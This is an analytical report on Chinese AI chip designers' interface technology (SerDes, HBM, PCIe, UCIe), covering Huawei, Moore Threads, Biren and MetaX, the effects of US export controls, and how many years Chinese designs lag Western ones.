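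Huawei had deployed more than 300 of these systems by September 2025. A year later it had deployed more than 1,000, according to 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026) ("Huawei Connect 2026 opens"). If each had 384 accelerators, 1,000 systems would contain 384,000 Ascend 910Cs and more than five million UnifiedBus links between nodes and switch racks. 董 (2026), in *华为全联接大会：昇腾960超节点正式发布* ("Huawei Connect: the Ascend 960 SuperPoD officially launches"), says the 1,000 systems use the newer Ascend 950. That is probably a mistake, because Xu also gave the number for the 910C.

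Huawei's links have therefore reached volume shipment, the strongest level of evidence. The total doesn't separate chips with SMIC dies from those with TSMC dies, so it can't be used to determine when Huawei first had a SerDes on a domestic process.

### Optics beside the chip

Optical links use more power as systems grow. Huawei's planned Ascend 960 system, with 4,096 accelerators, would have needed 48,000 conventional optical modules. Huawei replaced them with 5,500 larger units called Hi-ONE, which it says saves more than 550 kW. That is about as much power as SemiAnalysis estimated the whole CloudMatrix 384 uses.

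A Hi-ONE unit carries 7.2 Tb/s and sits about 5 centimetres from the main chip, an arrangement called near-packaged optics. Signals travel that distance over copper and the rest of the way over fibre. The short copper path makes the SerDes easier to build. Huawei could have put the optics inside the chip's package, about 5 millimetres from the die. Xu said that would cost much more, and that a failed optical unit could then ruin the whole accelerator.

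Hi-ONE has lasers inside the module, while most competing designs keep them outside. Liao said a temperature change of a few degrees can stop such optics from working, and he called reliability the main obstacle to their adoption. Huawei said in its keynote that Hi-ONE was already in mass production, but Liao told reporters that it would enter mass production soon. Huawei was still testing the Ascend 960 system in September, according to Media OutReach Newswire's *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (2026), a company press release.

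A well-planned system can still use copper for many of its links. In the UB-Mesh design, passive copper makes up 86.7% of the cables. Its designers found that two methods of splitting the work produced about 97% of the traffic in training one of their models, and they could keep that traffic among nearby accelerators. Copper reaches two cabinets at most, so larger groups of accelerators need optics.

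Huawei's newest systems are smaller than it first planned. In 2025 it promised up to 8,192 accelerators in an Ascend 950 system and 15,488 in an Ascend 960 system. The Ascend 950 machine it exhibited in July 2026 had 1,024, and the Ascend 960 system it announced in September holds at most 4,096. Huawei can still join many systems into a larger cluster, and says it is deploying one with 256,000 accelerators. It hasn't explained the smaller sizes, though a chip shortage could be one reason.

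### What other companies can use

Most of Huawei's advantages would be hard for another accelerator designer to copy. It had experienced chip and network engineers before the restrictions began, and it has worked on communications equipment for more than three decades. Liao said computer architects came up with UnifiedBus and the networking team developed it. Huawei spent about 180 billion yuan on research in 2024, roughly 750 times Zhongyin's 2025 budget, although only part of Huawei's spending went to chips.

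By 2019 Huawei had shipped an accelerator with HBM2 and PCIe 4.0, and its engineers could draw on those interface designs, though the layouts needed porting. A company founded after the restrictions would have to buy or develop equivalents. The contracts for any Western blocks in Huawei's older chips aren't public, so it's unclear which ones Huawei could legally modify or move to SMIC.

Huawei's close relationship with SMIC is probably the hardest advantage to reproduce. Huawei's orders are large enough to justify SMIC's help, and its engineers can use measurements from one product to improve the next. But even Huawei can't get all the chips it wants. Xu said supply was too low to meet Chinese demand and that global supply and demand might not balance until about 2029, or later in mainland China.

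Huawei's main release to other companies is the UnifiedBus specification. Huawei published version 2.0 in September 2025 and invited other companies to build compatible products. A designer could use the specification to write a controller, but would still need a PHY for its chosen process. Huawei does not appear to publicly offer its SerDes or HBM PHY for licence. It says it makes its money from AI hardware, so it has little reason to help companies that make competing accelerators.

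A compatible accelerator could connect to Huawei's switches and processors, so its designer would not have to develop those chips. The designer would depend on Huawei to supply them and to develop future versions of the protocol. This dependence may suit a maker of storage devices or network cards better than a direct competitor of Huawei.

Near-packaged optics could spread. Huawei proposed a standard through the Optical Internetworking Forum, an industry body, and Xu said about 40 companies now support the approach. If other manufacturers make compatible modules, Chinese designers could use a short-reach SerDes for links between racks. They would still have to port it to SMIC's manufacturing process, but they wouldn't need to match Huawei's long-reach design.

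## AI chip designers under US restrictions: Moore Threads, Biren and MetaX

Moore Threads, Biren and MetaX are younger and smaller than Huawei, and they can't design every chip in a system themselves. The United States put Moore Threads and Biren on the Entity List in October 2023. MetaX doesn't appear to be on the list, but it is in a similar position because unlisted Chinese designers of AI chips later lost access to foreign 7 nm processes too. All three are turning to Chinese manufacturing, so they have to port any interface layout drawn for TSMC before they can use it. None of them appears to have published measurements of a fast interface on a Chinese process.

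### An extra year of access

The October 2023 rules added two Chinese chip companies and their affiliates to the list, as the law firm Simpson Thacher (2023) noted, so neither company could buy through a subsidiary. The listing applied not only to American sales but also to goods that foreign factories make with American technology. The Standard's *China AI chip firm Biren to launch Hong Kong IPO* reports that the listing prevented Biren from using TSMC.

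MetaX had access to TSMC's advanced production for about 13 months longer than Moore Threads and Biren. In November 2024, TSMC suspended production at 7 nm and below for Chinese AI companies in general, according to TechNode's *Chinese GPU unicorn Moore Threads files for IPO in China* (2024). The US restrictions on HBM exports followed in December.

MetaX's purchases changed sharply around that time. Its draft *招股说明书* (2025) ("Prospectus") for its Shanghai listing gives the five largest suppliers of production materials in each period but replaces some names with letters. A dash means the supplier wasn't in the top five.

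| Purchases, million yuan | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | First quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A: HBM | 8.0 | 63.6 | 326.8 | 92.1 |
| Company E: wafers and processing | 7.6 | 36.5 | – | – |
| Company D: wafers and processing | – | 56.7 | 398.0 | – |
| Company C: wafers and processing | – | – | – | 15.3 |

Company D supplied MetaX with about 100 million yuan of wafers and processing per quarter in 2024. In the first quarter of 2025 it supplied less than 13.6 million, the amount MetaX paid its fifth-largest supplier. MetaX's total purchases were only about 25% below the 2024 quarterly average, so a general slowdown can't explain the fall. Company D may be a foreign foundry or an agent for one, and Company C may be a Chinese foundry, but neither can be confirmed because the suppliers are identified only by letter.

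MetaX used the extra time to build up stock, and it attributes its 2024 stockpiling to geopolitics. Its prepayments to suppliers rose from 331 million yuan at the end of 2023 to 1,107 million in March 2025. Although Moore Threads is on the US Entity List, its prepayments rose to a similar level, from 76 million yuan at the end of 2023 to 1,135 million in June 2025, according to its *已审财务报表* (2025) ("Audited Financial Statements").

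### Foreign and in-house blocks

MetaX is the most open of the three about its dependence on foreign technology. It warns investors that its HBM, design software and some of its interface IP ultimately come from abroad. It also warns that some of these products are scarce or available from only one supplier, and that Chinese replacements of the same quality would be hard to find quickly. It doesn't specify which interfaces it buys.

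MetaX designed its own processor cores, instruction set and accelerator link, MetaXLink, which connects 2 to 64 cards. The link could still use a licensed SerDes, which MetaX's description doesn't rule out.

Moore Threads faces limits on buying or using IP and development tools that contain American technology, according to CITIC Securities' *发行保荐书* (2025) ("Sponsor's Letter"), written to support the company's Shanghai listing. The bank says Moore Threads has adjusted its supply chain but may have to pay more to switch suppliers. It doesn't name the affected IP blocks in that warning.

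| | Moore Threads | Biren | MetaX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | October 2023 | October 2023 | Apparently not listed |
| Described as in-house | GPU architecture, HBM controller | GPU designs | GPU cores, MetaXLink |
| Described as foreign or restricted | IP and tools with US technology | Certain foreign technologies | Some interface IP, design software, HBM |
| Stated replacement | Work with a Chinese foundry, packaging in China | Chinese foundries, packaging and memory | C600 and C700 chips on a Chinese supply chain |

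It is hard to tell how much any of the three spent on licensed interfaces. MetaX's supplier table covers only production materials, which came to about 18 million yuan in 2022. Its licence fees were probably part of the 648 million yuan it spent on research and development that year, so the lack of an IP company among its top five suppliers doesn't mean it bought little IP.

Moore Threads' accounts give a rough idea of how its spending on licences has changed. Its intangible assets, which normally include purchased licences, software and patents, fell from 139 million yuan at the end of 2022 to 63 million in June 2025. The company spent 166 million yuan in cash on fixed, intangible and other long-term assets in 2022, the last full year before the US added it to the Entity List, then 65 million in 2023 and 92 million in 2024. These totals include equipment, so spending on licences recorded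 as assets must have been lower.

The decline in Moore Threads' intangible assets is consistent with the company using up old licences and buying few new ones. But it could have counted some licence fees as research costs, which stayed above 1.3 billion yuan in both 2023 and 2024, or bought Chinese IP cheaply. The decline is therefore weak evidence on its own that the listing reduced its IP purchases.

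MetaX has also sold IP licences. They brought in 22.2 million yuan in 2023, all from one customer, and made up 43% of revenue from its main business. Licence income fell to 1 million yuan in 2024. The company presents its GPU technology as its own, so it probably licensed processor designs rather than interface designs.

### Moore Threads before and after its listing

Moore Threads has released four GPU architectures. Their specifications appear in Huaan Securities' *科创招股书梳理之摩尔线程篇* (2025) ("Reviewing STAR Market prospectuses: Moore Threads"), a broker's summary of the company's prospectus.

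| Architecture | Year | PCIe | Link between chips | Maximum memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudi | 2021 | 3.0 | None | 16 GB | 136 GB/s |
| Chunxiao | 2022 | 5.0 | None | 32 GB | 448 GB/s |
| Quyuan | 2023 | 5.0 | 240 GB/s | 48 GB | 768 GB/s |
| Pinghu | 2024 | 5.0 | 800 GB/s | 80 GB | Not disclosed |

Moore Threads released Quyuan in September 2023, a month before the listing, so only Pinghu came after the listing. Pinghu kept PCIe 5.0, but its chip-to-chip link is 3.3 times as fast as Quyuan's. If both chips use the same number of lanes and Quyuan's run at 32 Gb/s, Pinghu's must run at about 107 Gb/s, which would need a 112G SerDes. Moore Threads could instead have used more lanes at a lower speed.

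The memory interface probably changed too. Quyuan's memory bandwidth of 768 GB/s matches 384 data wires running at 16 Gb/s each, a normal speed for GDDR6 graphics memory. Moore Threads describes a later package that combines compute dies, HBM3E memory and separate dies for external connections. It isn't clear whether Pinghu uses that package.

Pinghu is only weak evidence that the listing did little harm, because Moore Threads probably began designing it in 2021 or 2022, when it could still license Western blocks and use foreign processes. Those dates are based on MetaX's estimate that a GPU takes two to three years to get from design to volume production. Moore Threads' next generation will be a better test, because its engineers will have done most of the work after October 2023.

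### A process design kit and an HBM controller

Moore Threads has developed a FinFET process design kit jointly with a Chinese foundry, according to the Huaan summary. It has also designed key GPU modules for the foundry's process and taped them out to verify them. Designers normally receive a finished kit from the foundry, so working on it jointly gives Moore Threads early access to the device models and a chance to correct them before it commits to a full chip.

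This could speed up a later PHY port. Getting and checking a kit is one of the shorter steps, so this saves little time directly, but better models could save much more if they prevented a failed test chip.

The summary doesn't name the foundry or the node. "FinFET" could mean SMIC's 14 nm process or one of its 7 nm-class processes. "Key GPU modules" could be arithmetic units, on-chip memories or interface circuits. The work shows that Moore Threads has reached the tape-out stage with some blocks on a Chinese process, but it isn't evidence of a working PCIe 5.0 or HBM PHY on that process.

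Moore Threads reports that its own HBM controller works with both foreign and Chinese HBM, which would be useful while US rules restrict foreign HBM. But the controller is easier to move than the PHY, the other half of the interface, and the Huaan summary doesn't mention a PHY. Moore Threads may have designed one, licensed one from a Chinese supplier, or kept using a foreign one.

Packaging is further along. Moore Threads says it has moved all its packaging and testing to China, including volume production of packages with a Chinese-made silicon interposer. The broker calls the method CoWoS, which is TSMC's name, but probably means any package of that type. With Chinese packaging, Moore Threads could connect a compute die to HBM without TSMC, if it had the memory and a working PHY.

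CITIC Securities' letter also reports that related companies accounted for 6.6% of Moore Threads' purchases in 2023, 36.4% in 2024 and 27.5% in the first half of 2025. The increase might reflect a new supply route after the US added Moore Threads to its Entity List. The bank's warning about these purchases doesn't identify the companies or what they sold.

### Biren

Biren lost more, because it had a very advanced chip when the restrictions began. In August 2022 it presented the BR100, which it claimed could match Nvidia's H100. The chip combined several dies and had PCIe 5.0 and CXL interfaces, according to Pandaily's *Biren Technology Secures CSRC Filing for Hong Kong IPO*.

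In October 2022 the United States restricted AI chips that combined high computing power with at least 600 GB/s of bandwidth to other chips. The Financial Times reported the following month that Biren had lowered the BR100's advertised link speed from 640 GB/s to below the limit. Biren needed the lower speed to keep its access to TSMC, even though its interface could run faster. The October 2023 listing ended that access regardless of the chip's speed.

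Biren now works only with Chinese foundries, packaging companies and memory suppliers, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Biren bets on China's AI silicon independence*. Caixin's *Cash-Hungry China AI Companies Turn to Hong Kong Listings* (2025) reports that Biren was selling three AI chips launched between 2023 and 2025 and planned to commercialise another, the BR20X, in 2026. Biren's chairman says in the company's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) that volume production of every form of the BR106 and BR166 was complete, and that customers were using the chips in clusters of thousands of cards.

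The BR106 went on sale in 2023, before the listing, so Biren presumably designed it for a foreign process. If its 2025 production used Chinese wafers, Biren must have ported the whole chip, including its host and memory interfaces, to a Chinese process. That would be one of the best results by any Chinese designer outside Huawei. But Biren could instead have packaged wafers it received before the cut-off. A teardown of a recent BR106 could identify the foundry.

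Under either explanation, it is unclear who designed the PHYs. Biren's engineers may have redrawn them, or the company may have bought replacements from a supplier such as Akrostar or Innosilicon. None of those suppliers has named Biren as a customer for a fast interface.

The listing's direct financial damage was modest compared with Biren's other costs. Tom's Hardware's *Biren kicks off Hong Kong IPO* reports that the listing contributed to a loss of 108.7 million yuan in 2023. Biren's net loss that year was 1,744 million yuan, so the listing accounts for at most 6% of it. Research spending fell from 1,018 million yuan in 2022 to 827 million in 2024, then rose 44% year on year in the first half of 2025. Porting and the BR20X could both have contributed to the increase.

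### What a cut-off removes and what it leaves

The effect of losing a supplier depends on what the buyer already has and where it plans to manufacture the chip.

| Item | After a cut-off |
|---|---|
| PHY layout already delivered | Works on its original process, if that process is still open |
| Controller source code | Engineers can move it to another process |
| Fixes and technical support | Stop |
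| Port to another process | The buyer has to do it or find another supplier |
| Block for the next standard | The buyer can't license it |
| Design software | Works until its licence key expires |

Moore Threads and Biren therefore lost both new licences and access to TSMC. The end of new licences alone would have hurt them gradually, since they could have kept making chips with the blocks they already had. But without TSMC, the PHY layouts drawn for its processes were almost useless for new production. In 2025 MetaX could in principle still license a Western PHY for 7 nm, but it could no longer have TSMC make a new AI chip with it.

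Some buyers may not have a complete layout. A supplier can deliver only a block's outline and connection points, then have the foundry insert the real circuits at tape-out. This protects the supplier's design, but after a cut-off the buyer still needs the supplier's cooperation for every new chip. A white-box licence avoids that problem if it includes all the files.

Soft IP is easier to keep using, but the law can still restrict its use. A designer that turns an American controller into a layout and sends it to SMIC may be transferring American technology to another company on the Entity List. This could be why CITIC Securities warns of limits on using IP as well as buying it. Zhongyin's lawyers concluded that some such projects are legal, so the details of each licence matter.

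Chip design software can't be used for as long as a layout, because it usually needs a key that expires after a fixed period. A US rule of December 2024 clarified that these keys fall under the same controls as the software they unlock, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A company on the US Entity List therefore can't avoid the controls by renewing only the key for an old copy of a program.

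### The 2025 halt in software sales

For about five weeks in 2025, the United States extended part of this treatment to all of China. In late May, the Commerce Department sent letters to Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, the three main suppliers of chip design software. Cadence disclosed that its letter required a licence to export design software and technology to anyone in China, or to Chinese military users elsewhere. Synopsys received its letter on 29 May and suspended sales in China. The department withdrew the restrictions on 2 July, and the companies began restoring customers' access.

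The restrictions that Cadence described didn't single out interface IP. A PHY layout could count as "technology", however, and Synopsys' IP business appears to have suffered. Its IP revenue fell about 8% from a year earlier, to $428 million, in the quarter from May to July. Its chief executive, Sassine Ghazi, blamed disruption to new chip projects in China, problems at a large foundry customer and some of the company's own product decisions, so it is unclear how much of the fall the halt caused. In late July, Cadence raised its sales forecast for the year.

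Shares in Empyrean and other Chinese software suppliers rose when news of the letters broke, but chip designers had little time to change suppliers. Porting an LPDDR5X PHY takes at least 17 months, so a customer that started on the first day of the halt would have completed less than a tenth of the work by the time it ended. VeriSilicon still counted Synopsys and Cadence among its main suppliers for 2025 as a whole.

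The episode also changed less for Moore Threads and Biren, which had been on the Entity List for 19 months. MetaX had more to lose, but its draft prospectus, filed in June with the halt still in force, singled out advanced manufacturing and HBM as the areas where US policy was already restricting it. The prospectus mentioned design software and interface IP only as things MetaX bought from abroad. Although MetaX may have written this passage before the letters arrived, the passage fits the view that a few weeks without new software did less harm than losing a foundry.

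In a longer halt, software keys would expire, engineers would lose access to corrections, and a designer mid-project might be unable to complete the final checks before tape-out. The five-week halt was too short to test whether Chinese suppliers could fill those gaps, but it showed that Washington can stop the sales within days. That gives unlisted companies a reason to pay for a Chinese alternative before they need one.

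### The rules in late 2026

The end of the halt didn't restore free trade in design tools. Several older rules still matter, and they affect the three companies differently.

Moore Threads and Biren need a licence for American software or IP because the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has listed them. BIS can list a company because it poses a significant risk, even without evidence of past misconduct, and the company can lose its suppliers as a result.

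MetaX can buy more freely, but what it can buy depends on where the chip will be made. Under the December 2024 rules, a supplier needs a licence to export design software or related technology if it knows the customer will use it to design an advanced chip for manufacture in China. Logic chips count as advanced at 16 or 14 nm and below, so the rule covers SMIC's 7 nm-class processes. An unlisted designer may be able to use American tools for a chip made in Taiwan but not for the same chip made in Shanghai. This is a problem for MetaX, which is developing its C600 and C700 chips for a Chinese supply chain.

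The January 2025 foundry rule on advanced logic chips makes Taiwan a difficult alternative. Under the two rules, Chinese accelerator designers have American tools for processes they can't easily use, but the tools for the processes they can use are restricted.

In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but that November it suspended the change for one year. Access to IP for a listed company's subsidiary could therefore depend on whether the department renewed the suspension when it expired in November 2026.

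### Designing around HBM

A designer can also choose an architecture that doesn't need the missing block. Dongfang Suanxin, a Chinese chip company, did this with a 14 nm AI chip it presented in July 2026. The chip uses DRAM stacked directly with the processor instead of HBM placed beside it.

The main advantage is the number of connections. HBM3 delivers its 819 GB/s over 1,024 data wires at 6.4 Gb/s each. If the DRAM sits directly on the processor, the designer can make thousands more connections across the face of the die. As an illustration, 10,240 connections at a tenth of the speed give the same bandwidth:

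10,240 × 0.64 ÷ 8 = 819 GB/s

At a spacing of 10 micrometres, those connections would occupy only about 1 square millimetre. They are very short, so each needs only a small driver and receiver. Timing is much easier than in HBM3 because a bit lasts 1,560 picoseconds at 0.64 Gb/s, compared with 156 in HBM3. The designer still needs a memory controller and clock circuits, but not a conventional HBM PHY. The design also avoids the US restrictions on HBM stacks, as long as a Chinese company can supply the DRAM.

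Stacking DRAM on the processor moves the difficulty from circuit design to manufacturing. The processor and DRAM dies have to line up precisely, and a bad bond or a faulty die can ruin the whole stack. DRAM also loses its stored charge faster as it gets hotter, so placing it against a busy processor makes cooling harder. The processor's area limits how much memory each layer can hold, while a conventional accelerator can add more HBM stacks around its edge. A chip of this kind could have excellent memory bandwidth but too little capacity for a large model, so users would have to spread the model over many chips.

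Those chips would need fast links to one another, which stacked DRAM does not provide. Sixteen lanes of the SMIC 14 nm SerDes in Design & Reuse's catalogue would carry only about 16 GB/s in each direction. A company could design a faster SerDes at 14 nm, or put the external links on a separate die made with a different process.

A chip made on the older 14 nm process fits fewer transistors into the same area than a 7 nm one and generally uses more energy per calculation. Stacked memory can make up for this when a program spends most of its time waiting for data, as a language model often does while generating text. It helps much less in training, where arithmetic is more often the limit. A fair comparison with an HBM accelerator would therefore need the chip's memory capacity, power consumption and speed on a complete model, as well as its peak bandwidth.

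## How many years behind, interface by interface

When they can use a foreign foundry, Chinese designers are up to about a year and a half behind on HBM interfaces, three to four years behind on PCIe and more than four years behind on the fastest SerDes. Few interface designs have a confirmed date on a mainland Chinese process. The best-documented one, a DDR5 PHY, came eight years after the first American version. Chinese accelerators were within a year of Nvidia and AMD on both PCIe and HBM by 2022, but have since fallen two to four years behind on memory.

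### The Western and Taiwanese dates

Working silicon is the most useful stage to compare, because suppliers on both sides announce it and it doesn't depend on a customer's schedule.

Synopsys received its first 7 nm PCIe 5.0 PHY from the factory in December 2018. *First PCIe 5.0 32GT/s PHY IP* (Design & Reuse, 2018), a Synopsys blog post written a few days later, before the standard was final, shows an eye diagram from the chip. By October 2019, Astera Labs had announced a complete PCIe 5.0 system that combined an Intel test chip, Synopsys' controller and PHY, and its own retimer (Astera Labs, 2019). Cadence showed PCIe 6.0 silicon on TSMC's 5 nm process in October 2021.

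For accelerator links, Cadence (2018) announced a silicon-proven 112G long-reach SerDes at 7 nm in October 2018. The first 224G demonstration was at a trade show in Basel in September 2022, according to Synopsys' *Leading the Charge in High-Bandwidth Interconnects with 224G PHY IP*. A year later, Cadence (2023) reported that its long-reach 224G design worked on the first attempt on TSMC's 3 nm process.

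Cadence also has the earliest dates for ordinary memory interfaces. It ran a DDR5 interface at 4,400 MT/s on a TSMC 7 nm test chip in May 2018 (Cadence, 2018), and it announced a silicon-proven LPDDR5X PHY for 8,533 Mb/s in December 2022.

For HBM, most of the early dates come from GUC, a Taiwanese designer of custom chips. GUC (2022) showed an HBM3 PHY working at 7.2 Gb/s with SK hynix's first samples in July 2022. GUC (2023) reached 8.4 Gb/s on TSMC's 5 nm process 14 months later. Alphawave Semi (2024) ran Micron's HBM3E at 9.2 Gb/s in June 2024, three months before GUC (2024) reported the same speed. GUC (2025) taped out an HBM4 PHY in April 2025, and GUC (2026) showed it working with a partner's memory at 12 Gb/s a year later.

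GUC's die-to-die work followed a similar schedule. It taped out a 32 Gb/s UCIe PHY on TSMC's 3 nm process in January 2024 and announced working silicon in March 2025, before finishing tests across all process corners. At 64 Gb/s, four suppliers taped out designs within about seven months. Alphawave was first, around September 2025, according to Converge Digest's *Alphawave Semi Tapes Out 64 Gbps UCIe Gen3 on TSMC 3nm*. Cadence (2025) followed in December and GUC (2026) in February. Design & Reuse's *Synopsys Advances Die‑to‑Die Connectivity with 64G UCIe IP Tape‑Out* (2026) reported Synopsys's tape-out, on a 2 nm process, in April.

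GUC took 12 months to go from tape-out to a working demonstration for HBM4 and 14 months for UCIe. Both figures fall within the 8 to 16 months estimated for a PHY port to SMIC, so this stage is slow even for a company with close ties to TSMC.

### DDR5, worked in full

Niuxin Semiconductor (牛芯半导体), a Chinese interface supplier founded in 2020, provides the best-dated result on a mainland process. Design & Reuse's *Niuxin's domestic advanced process DDR5/LPDDR5 IPs have both achieved a breakthrough* (2026) reported on 18 May 2026 that its DDR5 and LPDDR5 blocks had passed verification at 6,400 Mb/s on an advanced Chinese process. The domestic-process lag is therefore:

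May 2026 − May 2018 = 8.0 years

The standard lag counts Chinese blocks made on any process. Innosilicon said in July 2025 that its DDR5 block was already in customers' products, so the lag is at most 7.2 years. The true figure is probably lower, because products take time to develop and Niuxin had measured 8,400 Mb/s on a more advanced node at some earlier date.

Two adjustments would shorten the eight-year lag. Cadence's 2018 chip was a prototype for a draft standard, and nobody could buy DDR5 memory that year. Counting from July 2020, when JEDEC published the standard, gives a lag of 5.8 years. Niuxin's block is also 45% faster than Cadence's prototype, so a comparison at equal speed would start later and give a shorter lag.

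The lag is most likely six to eight years, but it could be longer. Niuxin described its 8,400 Mb/s result as a measurement but used the word "verification" for the 6,400 Mb/s one, which could mean simulation. If Niuxin had no working chip in May, the lag has already reached 8.6 years.

### The lag table

The table gives the lag for the other interfaces, calculated the same way, as of 5 December 2026. "At most" means the Chinese block may have worked before the date given, and "at least" means no confirmed Chinese date exists. The table includes circuits that Huawei and Montage built for their own chips, even though other companies can't license them.

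| Interface | First outside silicon | Chinese case used | Standard lag (years) | Domestic-process lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe 5.0 | December 2018, TSMC 7 nm | Montage retimer, in production January 2023 | At most 4.1 | At least 8.0 |
| PCIe 6.0 | October 2021, TSMC 5 nm | Montage retimer samples, January 2025 | 3.3 | At least 5.1 |
| 112G SerDes, long reach | October 2018, 7 nm | Huawei test chip, February 2021 | 2.3 | At least 8.1 |
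| 224G SerDes | September 2022 | Innosilicon, taped out only | At least 4.2 | At least 4.2 |
| DDR5 | May 2018, TSMC 7 nm | Innosilicon, July 2025; Niuxin, May 2026 | At most 7.2 | 8.0 |
| LPDDR5X | December 2022 | Innosilicon, by July 2025; Huawei phone chip, November 2025 | At most 2.6 | At most 2.9 |
| HBM3, 7.2 Gb/s | July 2022 | Innosilicon, 2022 or 2023 | 0 to 1.5 | At least 4.4 |
| HBM3E, 8.4 Gb/s | September 2023, TSMC 5 nm | Innosilicon, by April 2025 | At most 1.6 | At least 3.2 |
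| HBM4 | April 2026, TSMC 3 nm | None confirmed | At least 0.6 | At least 0.6 |
| UCIe, 32 Gb/s | March 2025, TSMC 3 nm | None confirmed | At least 1.7 | At least 1.7 |
| UCIe, 64 Gb/s (tape-out) | About September 2025, TSMC 3 nm | None | At least 1.2 | At least 1.2 |

Several lower bounds in the last column would fall if a supplier's claim were true. In December 2024, Akrostar said it had delivered an HBM3E PHY for a domestic process at 7.2 Gb/s. If that PHY worked, the domestic lag for HBM3 is only 2.4 years. Akrostar also claimed a 32 Gb/s UCIe PHY that month, three months before GUC announced what it called the first working silicon at that speed. The table leaves out the UCIe claim because it would be surprising if Akrostar had working silicon first and published no measurement.

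Innosilicon's HBM entries also depend on its own images. Its HBM3 test image shows 6.4 Gb/s, so the comparison with GUC's 7.2 Gb/s slightly favors Innosilicon. In July 2025 Innosilicon listed 9.6 Gb/s HBM3E interfaces among the products it had delivered, which would put it about a year behind Alphawave's 9.2 Gb/s demonstration. Its HBM4 eye diagram dates from April 2025 or earlier and would put it ahead of GUC if it came from a real chip. The diagram is more likely a simulation, because GUC was announcing the first HBM4 tape-out around that time.

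Chinese suppliers will probably trail Western ones by 4.4 to 5.1 years at 224G, if Innosilicon's June 2026 tape-out leads to working silicon in the usual 8 to 16 months.

A customer who wants a licence may face a longer lag than the table shows. Huawei's 2021 SerDes was never on sale, and the first Chinese supplier to claim volume production of a 112G block, Innosilicon, did so 7.6 years after Cadence's announcement. For PCIe 5.0 speeds, one recent option is a 32G SerDes launched in 2025 by UniVista (合见工软), a Chinese company that mainly sells chip design software, according to Huanqiu's *EDA国产进阶,合见工软以重大技术革新重塑行业格局* (2025) ("Chinese design software advances as UniVista reshapes the industry"). UniVista says its interface IP supports advanced processes in China and abroad, but the claim covers its whole range and isn't specific to this block. The LPDDR5X lag of 2.9 years on a Chinese process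 is also for a Huawei design. Zhongyin's licensable version was probably still in testing in December 2026, which makes its lag at least four years.

Montage announced its PCIe 6.0 certification on 24 August 2026, nine days before a Cadence compliance announcement that appears in Design & Reuse's *Design IP News*. Measured by compliance announcements, there is no lag, although Cadence had working silicon almost five years earlier.

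### Where the cases agree

Chinese suppliers nearly always develop their interface designs on foreign processes first. Zhongyin had a 4 nm LPDDR5X PHY before it taped out one on a domestic process, and Niuxin reached 8,400 Mb/s on a foreign process before it reached 6,400 Mb/s on a domestic one. In September 2025, Innosilicon (2025) listed TSMC processes from 28 nm to 3 nm for its silicon-proven blocks. Even Akrostar, which promotes its domestic blocks most strongly, sells a memory PHY proven at TSMC. Design & Reuse's *DDR5/DDR4/LPDDR5 Combo PHY IP* lists it at 4,800 Mb/s on TSMC's 12 nm process.

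Chinese suppliers usually develop digital circuits before analogue ones. Moore Threads has an HBM controller that works with Chinese and foreign memory, but it hasn't described a PHY of its own. Montage is the exception, because the SerDes is the hardest part of its retimer and the protocol logic is fairly simple.

Whether Chinese designs appear first in finished chips or as licensed blocks depends on the interface. The best evidence for PCIe and long-reach SerDes comes from Montage and Huawei, neither of which licenses its circuits. Licensing companies have done better in memory, where Innosilicon was selling an LPDDR5X block years before Huawei's Kirin 9030 appeared. A memory PHY always connects to a DRAM chip, and phones provide a large market for it. A long-reach SerDes has to work across many boards and cables, so a company that designs the whole system or sells its own retimers gets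 far more chances to test one.

Western suppliers can also offer many interfaces on one process, an advantage that dates for single interfaces don't capture. Synopsys' *Industry's Broadest IP Portfolio for TSMC N3E Achieves First-Pass Silicon Success* lists UCIe, 224G and 112G SerDes, DDR5, LPDDR5X and PCIe 5.0 on one 3 nm process. An accelerator designer needs every interface on the same process, so the last block to be ready determines when the chip can go to the foundry. On SMIC's 7 nm-class processes, a customer would have to collect blocks from several suppliers and could still lack a proven HBM or long-reach PHY.

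### Accelerators on sale

The product lag compares launches or first shipments of accelerators, whoever designed their interfaces.

| Generation | First Nvidia or AMD chip | First Chinese chip | Lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe 4.0 | AMD MI60, November 2018 | Huawei Ascend 910, August 2019 | 0.8 |
| PCIe 5.0 | Nvidia H100, October 2022 | Moore Threads Chunxiao, November 2022 | 0.1 |
| PCIe 6.0 | Nvidia Blackwell Ultra, second half of 2025 | None found | At least 1 |
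| HBM2 | Nvidia P100, 2016 | Huawei Ascend 910, August 2019 | About 3 |
| HBM2E | Nvidia A100 80 GB, November 2020 | Enflame T20, July 2021 | 0.7 |
| HBM3 | Nvidia H100, October 2022 | Huawei Ascend 950DT, November 2026 | 4.1 |
| HBM3E | Nvidia H200, mid-2024 | None confirmed | At least 2.4 |

Until 2022 the lag was shrinking quickly. Enflame, a Shanghai chip designer, launched its T20 eight months after Nvidia's first HBM2E product, and Moore Threads was only a month behind Nvidia on PCIe 5.0. Those short lags reflect access to foreign foundries and, in Enflame's case, to South Korean memory.

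The HBM3 row is the least certain. The 950DT uses Huawei's own memory, which may not follow the HBM3 standard, and a smaller company may have shipped a few HBM3 chips from stockpiled memory without announcing it. The lag is also shorter when measured by total bandwidth instead of memory generation. Huawei's 910C, from early 2025, reaches 3.2 TB/s with eight stacks of older HBM2E, within 5% of the H100's 3.35 TB/s. By that measure Huawei was a little over two years behind, though the 910C needed two compute dies and more memory stacks than the H100.

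### What older memory costs

A language model often spends most of its time reading its own weights from memory. When it writes an answer for one user, it has to read every active weight once for each token, a word or part of a word. If memory is the only limit:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

For example, a model with 70 billion one-byte weights (70 GB) might run on an accelerator with six memory stacks. Synopsys gives up to 460 GB/s for an HBM2E stack. TechInsights' *Samsung 12Hi HBM from AMD MI350X Floorplan Analysis* (2025) gives 1,250 GB/s for the Samsung HBM3E stack in an AMD accelerator.

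| Memory | Speed per pin | One stack | Six stacks | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2E | 3.6 Gb/s | 460 GB/s | 2.8 TB/s | 39 |
| HBM3 | 6.4 Gb/s | 819 GB/s | 4.9 TB/s | 70 |
| HBM3E | 9.8 Gb/s | 1,250 GB/s | 7.5 TB/s | 107 |

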